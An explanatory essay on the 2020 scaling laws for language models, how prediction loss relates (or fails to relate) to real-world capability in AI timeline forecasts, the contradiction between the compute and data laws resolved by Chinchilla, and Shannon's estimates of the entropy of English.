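# The gap between language-model loss and real-world capability in AI timeline forecasts of 2020

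## Prediction loss and the steps from compute to a date

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that prediction error falls along smooth, simple curves as the model, the data and the computing power grow. The curves were regular enough to estimate the error of a model trained with far more computing power than any yet built. Many people took them as evidence about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI systems will match humans at most kinds of work. But the compute curve relates computing power only to prediction error. Getting from there to a date takes three more steps,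 and in 2020 nobody had a measured law for any of them.

### What the loss measures

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a token covered 4.3 characters on average, and the vocabulary had 50,257 entries. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every entry, and training raises the probability of the one that comes next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A model that predicts the next token can therefore assign a probability to any text.

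The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Take the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came, and compute $-\ln p$. That number is the model's surprise at the token. It is zero if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The loss is the average surprise over a long stretch of text on which the model did not train:

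$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A lower loss is better. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. People also quote the perplexity, $e^L$ for a loss in nats, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprise. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257, the vocabulary size, and a loss of 10.8 nats.

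GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, makes a good worked example. Its loss was about 1.73 nats per token.

- Multiplying by 1.44 gives 2.50 bits per token.
- Raising $e$ to the power 1.73 gives a perplexity of 5.6. With some fifty thousand tokens to choose from, GPT-3 was on average about as unsure as someone picking among five or six equally likely ones.
- Dividing 2.50 bits by 4.3 characters gives about 0.58 bits per character.

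The last conversion is the roughest, because the figure of 4.3 comes from Kaplan and colleagues' web text, while GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture. It also matters most for comparisons, because losses per token aren't directly comparable between models with different vocabularies, and people in guessing experiments usually guess letters rather than tokens.

Published results mix these units. The results table in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, lists a perplexity of 35.76 for one collection of text and 0.93 bits per character for another. Even two perplexities for the same model can be hard to compare. GPT-3 has a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an older test collection, and 5.6 on text like its training data. The Treebank figure is measured per word instead of per token, and the writing is of a different kind.

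### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted up. It wrote coherent paragraphs and, without task-specific training, could answer some questions about a passage or produce a crude summary.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A user sets it a task by writing an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. Although it was trained only to predict text, this single network could translate, do three-digit arithmetic and answer trivia questions. It did little better than chance on some other tests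 that a person would find no harder.

The computation in such a training run depends on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and the correction step that follows takes about twice as many operations, so a run takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The 2020 papers express this in petaflop/s-days, or PF-days. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine doing 10^15 operations a second completes in a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days.

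### The power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Their parameter counts leave out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because the trends are cleaner without them. They measured how the loss depends on one quantity when the others are plentiful. In each case a power law fitted well, with the loss proportional to the quantity raised to a small negative exponent.

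| What grows | Fitted loss, in nats per token | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | loss falls 20% |
| Compute, C, in PF-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | loss falls 11% |

The third row matters most for forecasts, because compute is what money buys. It assumes that the developer spends each budget in the best way, with the model size that gives the lowest loss for that much computation and with small enough batches of data. (At one fixed batch size the exponent was 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues recommend the other trend for predictions.)

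With an exponent as small as 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11% (10^(-0.05) ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by a smaller amount than the last but by the same percentage, so the points lie along a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

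Two other findings strengthened the impression that scale was nearly all that mattered. First, the network's shape had little effect. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of forty, with total size fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent. Second, models trained only on the web text also improved on books and Wikipedia. Their loss on this unfamiliar material was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in parallel with their loss on the web text.

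The paper acknowledges that its fits had no theory behind them, which made it hard to know when to trust them. It also notes that the curves have to flatten eventually, because text is never perfectly predictable, and that the compute law and the data law contradict each other if extended far enough.

GPT-3 was the first big test. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted beforehand that a giant language model would keep improving, and the project used the scaling laws to help decide how large the model and its dataset should be. Brown and colleagues found that the power law for compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with little or no departure. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, print the formula fitted to the GPT-3 models as (C / 3.47 × 10^8)^(-0.048). Multiplied out, this is

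$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

with $C$ in PF-days and $L$ in nats per token. At 3,640 PF-days, $C^{0.048}$ is 1.48, and 2.57 divided by 1.48 is 1.73. This is where the figure for GPT-3's loss comes from: it is the value of the fitted curve at GPT-3's compute. The January law, fitted to models no larger than GPT-2, gives 1.76 at the same point. The two fits use different test text and count compute a little differently, so the near-agreement is partly luck. Still, a forecast across two orders of magnitude had come out about right, which is rare in any field.

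Other developers soon built models of the same class, including Gopher, LaMDA and Jurassic-1-Jumbo. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes the relation between scale and performance in this class as often regular enough to call a law. Kaplan and colleagues use "performance" to mean the loss, so taking it to mean what a model can do goes beyond what they measured.

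### The four steps

An argument that uses these curves to predict the year AI will match humans has four parts, though they may not all be stated.

1. **Compute to loss.** A training run of a given size produces a model with a given loss.
2. **Loss to tasks.** A model with that loss can do certain things, such as pass an exam or write a working program.
3. **Tasks to useful work.** A system that can do those things can also do a job, or a large enough part of one to replace or speed up the people who do it now.
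4. **Work to a date.** Somebody will have the money, chips and data for a run of that size by a certain year.

In 2020, only the step from compute to loss had a measured law. For the step from loss to task performance, there were only scattered data points and a 2019 argument by Radford and colleagues about a model that predicts all text as well as possible. Translated sentences and answered questions are text, and the web contains many of them, so such a model would also predict the right translations and answers. They argued that the objective for a particular task is the language-modelling objective evaluated on part of the sequence, so the two share a global minimum. In its announcement, OpenAI concluded that task performance should keep rising with more compute and data.

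The argument is sound, at least in the simplified setting that Radford and colleagues describe. But it applies only to a model that has reached the minimum loss, and no real model has. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the remaining question was whether anyone could train a model that far in practice. The argument can't be used to predict the order in which abilities will appear as a model's loss falls, or the loss at which to expect any of them.

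The step from performance on tasks to useful work was hardly better established. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard language-modelling tests, but Radford and colleagues judged its performance on practical tasks, without training specific to them, "still far from use-able". Brown and colleagues gave two reasons why the same problem might persist at larger scale. The first was reliability. In a discussion of misuse, they imagined a propaganda bot that is coherent 99% of the time. A person still has to read everything it writes to catch the remaining 1%, which limits how much labour it saves. The second was that the training objective "weights every token equally", so a trivial word counts as much as one that determines the answer. They added that a useful assistant may be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions, and they expected that pure prediction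 would at some point need help from other methods, such as learning from human feedback or reinforcement learning. If so, the predictor's loss only partly determines what the finished system can do.

The date depends on how much money organisations have and whether they believe in scaling enough to spend it. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is probably the best-known case for taking the curves seriously. It points out that GPT-3 had used only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from a few years before, and had cost perhaps five million dollars at list prices. A big company or a government could afford runs a hundred or a thousand times larger, but Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course and pay for them, let alone start an arms race.

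Because the exponent is small, a small mistake about the loss that a task requires becomes a large mistake about compute, and therefore about the date. To estimate a date, a forecaster has to run the first law backwards, from a target loss to the compute that reaches it. Inverting the GPT-3 fit gives compute proportional to the loss raised to the power of about -21. Suppose the forecaster believes that some ability appears at a loss of 1.40 nats, but it really appears at 1.26, a tenth lower. The compute needed is then nine times what the forecaster thought. If the guess is 5% too high, the error is a factor of three. The small exponent also makes the next model's loss easy to predict, but nobody had a law for the loss that a task requires.

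### How the people who drew the curves described the gap

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in the closing discussion of their January 2020 paper, writing that it will be important to find out whether continued improvement in the loss turns into improvement on relevant language tasks. They caution that smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative change. They compare this to an economy, whose aggregate output grows smoothly without the growth curve showing which inventions lie underneath it. The smooth fall in loss might likewise hide what look like jumps in ability. For a forecaster, this means that an ability could arrive suddenly after a long stretch of unremarkable progress, or that the loss could keep falling for years without bringing the one ability that mattered.

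Four months later, in the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues considered whether a lower loss reflects only better modelling of incidental details in the training text. They rejected this explanation because lower loss had gone together with better scores across a broad range of tasks. This is real evidence that loss tracks something people care about, but it doesn't establish how much a given reduction in loss improves performance.

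In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues extended the scaling laws to images, video and mathematics. They still treated it as an open question how improvements in loss translate into performance on downstream tasks, meaning anything a model is used for besides predicting its own kind of data. Their best evidence came from images. They took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images, and the classification error kept falling with model size along a smooth power law, even for models whose generative loss had nearly stopped improving. They suggested that the "last few bits" of the loss may carry a good deal of meaning, and more generally that scaling laws for prediction imply better downstream performance as well. The result is encouraging for forecasts that reason from loss to ability, but if useful improvement continues while the loss barely moves, then the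 loss is a poor measure of that improvement in the region where a forecaster would most want to use it.

In the essay, Branwen asks what future scaled-up models would learn and answers, "I don't know." Branwen then asks whether anyone does and answers, "Not that I know of."

The arithmetic around that exchange mixes units, a mistake that other people repeated in good faith. Branwen takes GPT-2's loss to be about 3.3 and GPT-3's to be 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss. But 3.3 is in bits (it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10), while 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30. The table gives both models' losses in the same units, along with that of Branwen's hypothetical successor trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

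| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per character (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.6 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, if the fit holds | 1.24 | 1.79 | 3.5 | 0.42 |

GPT-3 had therefore cut the loss by about a quarter. This figure is approximate, because Branwen read GPT-2's perplexity off a chart and the two models were tested on different texts. If anything, the correction helps the case for scaling. Branwen had wondered what a further cut of about 30% might bring, given how much a cut of 50% had brought. In consistent units, the cut already made (25%) and the possible further cut (28%) are about the same size.

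It remains an argument from a single step. Branwen wrote that the underlying thesis, that ideal prediction requires real understanding, had long felt like a magic trick. The logic was hard to fault, but the necessary scale might have been out of reach, or the models might have used their capacity on surface details forever. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. A later critique on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepts that a good enough predictor of text would in principle have to be intelligent, but argues that an asymptotic result is of little use without some idea of when models get close enough. For a feasible next step in scale, the critique says, the enthusiasts' usual argument relies entirely on the premise that GPT-3 is meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

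Anyone with a theory of how loss turns into ability could have predicted what the next models would be able to do. In a note dated December 2020, Branwen observed that almost no researcher had been willing to predict publicly which specific capabilities a model of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have, or at what size models would gain the capabilities they still lacked.

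## The point where the 2020 scaling curves cross

Kaplan and colleagues noted that their compute law and their data law contradict each other at a large enough scale, where the compute law predicts a lower loss for a model trained in the most efficient way than the data law allows for its training data. They put the crossing point at about 10^4 PF-days, less than three times the 3,640 PF-days used to train GPT-3 a few months later. Anyone who used the compute law to forecast a date had to extend it to scales where it might no longer hold.

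### How the contradiction arises

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. In their fits, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as many tokens, and stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level that unlimited training would reach.

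The number of tokens then follows from the model size. A run takes six operations per parameter per token, so dividing the compute by 6N gives the tokens processed. The paper's compute law uses the minimum compute that could reach a given loss, and a run at a practical batch size needs twice that. If the run never reuses a token, the dataset is

$$D(C) = \frac{2C}{6\,N(C)} \approx 4 \times 10^{10} \times C^{0.26}$$

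tokens, with C in PF-days. This is very slow growth: it takes about 14 times the compute to double the tokens. It is also the most data the run can use, because a developer can always repeat tokens but can't train on more distinct tokens than the run processes.

The data law describes the loss a model reaches on a limited dataset when it may reread the text for as long as that helps. Its exponent is 0.095, so putting D(C) into it gives a limit that falls with compute as

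$$L(D(C)) \propto C^{-0.26 \times 0.095} \approx C^{-0.025}$$

while the compute law falls as C^(-0.050), twice as fast. At one PF-day there is no conflict, since the compute law gives 2.66 nats and the data limit is far below it, at 1.98. But each tenfold increase in compute lowers the first number by 11% and the second by only about 5.5%, so the gap closes. Past the point where they meet, the compute law predicts that a model will learn more from one pass over its tokens than the data law allows from any number of passes.

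The published values for the meeting point are about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token. Anyone can redo the sum by setting the two laws equal:

$$\left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050} = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{4 \times 10^{10} \times C^{0.26}}\right)^{0.095}$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 0.978 − 0.050 ln C = 0.685 − 0.0247 ln C. So ln C is 0.293 / 0.0253, or about 11.6, and the curves cross at about 1.1 × 10^5 PF-days. That is about ten times the published compute figure, and the loss there is 1.49 nats instead of the published 1.7.

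### How far the crossing can move

Most of the discrepancy comes from a factor-of-two difference between two token counts in the paper. The main text gives 4 × 10^10 tokens at one PF-day, but an appendix table gives 2 × 10^10, with an exponent of 0.27. Dividing one PF-day of compute by the paper's formula for model size gives 2.2 × 10^10, which agrees with the appendix. With the appendix values, the laws meet at 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days, 1.2 × 10^12 parameters and 1.67 nats, close to the published values, but the token count is 2.5 × 10^11, a quarter of the published one.

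The data law also has two versions. The one above comes from training a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the web text. Kaplan and colleagues also fit the effects of size and data together, and for a model of unlimited size that fit gives a loss of (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103. The second version is arguably the better choice here, because the argument depends on a limit that no model can beat, however large.

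| Tokens for a budget C | Data law | Crossing, in PF-days | Loss there, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.67 |
| 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 1.49 |
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103 | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.42 |
| 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103 | 3.3 × 10^6 | 1.26 |

Every row uses constants from the same paper, yet the crossing moves by a factor of 300. The paper warned that its values were highly uncertain and could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, a range that now looks slightly too narrow. The crossing is so sensitive because the two lines, with slopes of −0.050 and −0.025 on logarithmic axes, meet at a shallow angle, so a small vertical shift in either one moves the crossing a long way horizontally. An error of 1% in either predicted loss moves it by about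 50%, and an error of 5% moves it by a factor of seven.

### Breakdown, or the entropy of language

Kaplan and colleagues offered two interpretations of the crossing. The one they called most obvious is that at least one of the laws stops holding at or before that point. This is hard to dispute, since two contradictory predictions can't both come true.

The bolder reading was a conjecture that the crossing marks the best performance that Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, can reach on text. If enlarging the model past 10^12 parameters requires data in a quite different proportion, a model of that size may already have extracted "all of the reliable information available in natural language data". The loss at the crossing, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor.

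The recalculated values make this hard to believe as a numerical estimate. The entropy of a given body of text is fixed, but the method yields anything from 1.26 to 1.67 nats depending on which of the paper's own fits one uses, so it has not measured that entropy. GPT-3 gave another reason for doubt within months. Its loss was about 1.73 nats, which would be within 2% of the lowest possible loss if the entropy were 1.7. The comparison is loose, because GPT-3's training text was a different mixture with its own entropy. Still, Brown and colleagues saw little sign of the levelling off one would expect so close to the minimum.

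### Learning everything in one pass

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues returned to the problem, mainly in models that generate images 8 or 16 pixels on a side, and found the same contradiction. For the 16-pixel images, the compute needed for efficient training grows as the amount of data to the power 3.9, so the data grow just as slowly with compute as they do for text. They point out that laws of this form had to cross, since any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere. At or before that point, the compute law, the data law or the rule for the best model size has to fail. To show how loosely the fits determined the location of the crossing, they shifted the exponent in the model-size rule by 5% each way, and the projected line spread into a wide band.

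Their hypothesis about which law fails starts from the learning curves, which plot a model's loss against the tokens it has processed so far. These curves always lie above the data law, because a model doesn't learn everything it could from a text in one pass. Larger models' curves, though, lie closer to the data law.

That suggests the compute law had been steep only because training was still inefficient, and that the inefficiency was running out. On this account, a dataset contains a limited amount that a model can learn, and a small model learns only a modest share of it on the first pass. More can be learned by training for longer or by using a larger model, which learns more from each token. At the scales of 2020, using a larger model required less compute, so the efficient plan put nearly all new compute into size. But the share learned on the first pass can't exceed 100%. Once a model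 gets close to that, making it larger gains almost nothing, and only new text will lower the loss. The compute curve then bends and follows the data law.

GPT-3 seemed to be near that stage already. The limit for its 300 billion training tokens under the January data law is 1.64 nats, only 5% below the loss GPT-3 reached. Henighan and colleagues allowed for an error of about 2% when they applied the law to GPT-3, because the text was different and the passages were longer, so the true gap might have been smaller or larger.

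The image results also count against reading the loss at the crossing as an entropy. For images 16 pixels on a side, the data and compute trends flatten towards nearly the same constant, 2,013 and 2,023 nats per image respectively. Henighan and colleagues subtracted these constants before plotting, and the lines still crossed. So the crossing for images lies above the estimated entropy, at a loss where the models still had something to learn. If text behaves in the same way, a crossing at 1.7 nats would be weak evidence about the entropy of text. They didn't repeat the conjecture for language, and wrote that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

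On the forum LessWrong, some readers of the October paper concluded that scaling on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3, because data would soon be the limit and little more was available. The largest source for GPT-3 was a filtered crawl of the web containing 410 billion tokens, which looked like most of the usable text in existence. A noticeably smarter successor would therefore have to learn from images or other kinds of data too. Other readers objected that large collections existed outside the general web, such as the code and discussions on GitHub, and that a model could learn plenty of general reasoning from those.

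### A different balance of size and data

For a while developers kept following the January 2020 advice. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 178 and 530 billion parameters, but trained on roughly 300 billion tokens each, as GPT-3 had. At six operations per parameter per token, training Megatron-Turing NLG took about 9,900 PF-days, almost exactly the compute at which the published curves cross.

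DeepMind's Gopher, which took about 6,700 PF-days to train, departed from the trend. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced it, plots loss against model size. The results from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fit a straight line well, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher is clearly off that line on many collections of text. The paper concludes that either Gopher was trained for too short a time or the power law was breaking down. The line still held on a collection of books, which is some evidence against the idea that models of this size had reached a general limit.

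The answer came three months later, and it was that Gopher had seen too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways. They trained each size for several different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the bottom of the resulting valley. And they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

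$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the irreducible loss, interpreted as the entropy of text. The A term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the B term is the loss added by finite data.

| Estimate | Best model size grows as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
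| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

A developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. The right ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. On a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, which corresponds to a loss about 4% lower, although they caution that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of the test material. Chinchilla also used a third less compute than Megatron-Turing NLG and beat it on three of the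 four common-sense tests for which both have scores.

This result removes the contradiction. The two January laws meet at some larger scale only if tokens grow more slowly than C^0.53, because 0.050 / 0.095 is 0.53. With the original plan's exponent of 0.26, they meet soon. With Chinchilla's exponents of 0.50 to 0.54, they are almost parallel. Putting Chinchilla's proportions into the January laws with an exponent of 0.50 moves the crossing beyond 10^37 PF-days. This calculation mixes fits to different text, so only the figure's enormous size is meaningful. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues can't produce a crossing. Its data limit is the loss with the model-size term at zero, and that term is always positive for a real model, so the model's loss is always above the limit. The January laws, by contrast, came from separate experiments, one set with plentiful data and one with scarce data,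 and nothing in the fitting forced them to agree.

The January paper contained a hint of this. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that data should grow with compute as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training text at the expense of new text. That exponent is twice the one in their plan for efficient training. Under this rule, a model of GPT-3's size needs about a trillion tokens. They did not apply the rule to efficient training, because those runs stop long before a model has learned all it can. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of the same size.

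Henighan and colleagues suggested in October that the best balance between model size and data might eventually shift towards data, and it did. But they expected the balance to change near the crossing, and Chinchilla's balance also held for the small models that the 2020 fits had covered. At 10^4 PF-days, the best model has a trillion parameters under the January plan, but about 80 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens under Chinchilla's proportions. By those proportions, a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and about 1.5 million PF-days.

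### Why the 2020 fits favoured size

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the model makes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so early readings came from models whose learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they could have been.

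The explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and made one correction at a time. The table shows how the exponent for the best model size changed with these corrections on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
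|---|---|
| The 2020 set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value corresponds to a raw figure of 0.88 in the 2020 data, which Kaplan and colleagues adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size. Learning-rate decay, the proposed explanation for the gap, accounts for 0.03 of it, and the last row reaches Chinchilla's exponent without any decay. The warm-up mattered more. It was so long that the smallest models had to train on extra tokens to finish it, which inflated their data needs and made data needs seem to grow slowly with model size.

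Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain most of the difference between the two laws. The 2020 parameter counts left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. These tables are negligible in a large model, but they make up half of a model with about ten million other parameters, and many of the 2020 models were smaller than that. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's fitted formula, recounted the parameters without embeddings, and simulated models over the 2020 range of sizes. This gave an exponent for model size between 0.74 and 0.78. As a check, they trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings.

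The simulated losses flatten towards a constant because Chinchilla's formula includes one. Yet a plain power law, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used, fit the small simulated models well, with an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, near the original 0.057. So a curve that later bends would still look like a straight line across the 2020 range. The long run of points on that line was weak evidence that it would continue, and a forecaster who extended it to estimate the loss of a much larger model was assuming that it would.

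Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) re-analysed the fitted formula and corrected its constants, which raised the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51, in line with Chinchilla's other two methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts in four ways. They found that the main results held despite sizable errors, though systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with scale.

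The form of the law is still unsettled. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters and tested on other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and the joint formula from 2020 explained 50%. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta argue that the 2020 formula's interaction between size and data is worth keeping. Chinchilla's formula adds the two effects separately. They measured an interaction throughout their grid of runs and restored it by raising the sum of Chinchilla's two penalty terms to a fitted power. When they predicted their largest runs from smaller ones, Chinchilla's formula missed by 5.2% on average and theirs by 0.7%. On a second grid, the errors were 2.5% and 2.3%. An error of about 5% is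 enough to move the 2020 crossing by a factor of seven.

### The supply of text since 2020

Chinchilla's training set passed one trillion tokens, the published crossing point, in 2022, and later training sets were far larger. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 models trained on about ten times more tokens than Chinchilla's rule recommends, with very strong results. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, that means about 15 trillion tokens, 15 times the crossing value and 50 times the number used to train GPT-3. Developers exceed the efficient ratio on purpose because, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained for longer than is efficient is cheap to run afterwards. Even small experiments have grown. One of the two grids that Videau and colleagues analysed includes runs on 512 billion tokens, though its models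 have at most 6.4 billion parameters.

The readers who expected data to become the thing to scale after GPT-3 were right, but they doubted that anyone could assemble ten times as much good text, which developers soon did.

### What the crossing implied about ability

If the bold conjecture had been right and 1.7 nats were the floor, GPT-3 would have been about 0.03 nats from perfect prediction while still doing little better than chance on some tests that people find easy. A forecaster could have concluded that near-perfect prediction of text isn't worth much, or that removing the last 0.03 nats of loss would add most of what GPT-3 lacked. The crossing doesn't help decide between these conclusions, because both laws behind it are about loss. Some people still used it as a reference point when extrapolating benchmark scores.

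Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage a model reads. No model can predict these tokens, so every model's loss rises by the same amount, though the models are just as capable as before. The meaningful quantity would then be the distance from the new minimum loss, and even a small reduction in that distance might bring a large gain in quality. Real text presumably contains some unpredictable material too. Without knowing how much, one can't tell whether a model with a loss of 1.7 nats has little left to gain or has its most important improvements still to come.

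Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute as Gopher, so a forecast based on the compute law alone would have given the two models the same loss and presumably the same abilities. But on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

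## The entropy of human text as a target

A loss curve doesn't show which loss corresponds to human ability, so a forecaster has to choose one. In 2020 people usually based that choice on the predictability of English. They reasoned that once a model predicts text as well as a person does, or as well as anything could, it should be able to do what a person can do with text. This argument involved three quantities, and people often used a number for one as if it described another.

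The three relevant quantities are the entropy of text, the human loss (that of a person predicting the same text), and the irreducible loss (the constant in a fitted scaling law). A predictor's loss is the entropy plus a penalty for getting the probabilities wrong. The penalty is never negative, so any measured loss, whether a person's or a model's, is an upper limit on the entropy. The mathematics doesn't determine whether people or models come closer to the entropy. The irreducible loss is weaker evidence about the entropy because nobody measures it. It comes from extending a formula beyond all the data, and it equals the entropy only if the formula holds that far and the models can learn everything there is to learn.

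### Guessing and betting on letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon started from letter counts. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each symbol would carry 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each symbol is lowers this to 4.03, and knowing the two preceding symbols lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he used a person instead, since anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics.

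The subject sees the text so far and guesses the next letter until the guess is right. In a sample of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess 79 times and two guesses eight times. The sequence of guess counts contains all the information in the text, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to reconstruct the text. One can therefore estimate the entropy of the text from the counts.

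The result is a range, because the counts leave out how confident the subject was. Suppose someone needs one guess for 80% of letters and two for the other 20%. Perhaps every letter was an 80-to-20 choice between two options, which is worth 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and 40% were coin flips, which produces the same counts but is worth only 0.40 bits. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ guesses, the entropy $F$ lies between two limits:

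$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Shannon's main experiment used a hundred passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of a hundred, which put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The upper limit holds for any guesser, but Shannon proved the lower one only for an ideal guesser, who tries letters in exact order of probability. Some rough calculations suggested that it holds for human guessers too. The 0.6 figure is therefore a lower limit on the entropy at that context length, not a score that anybody achieved.

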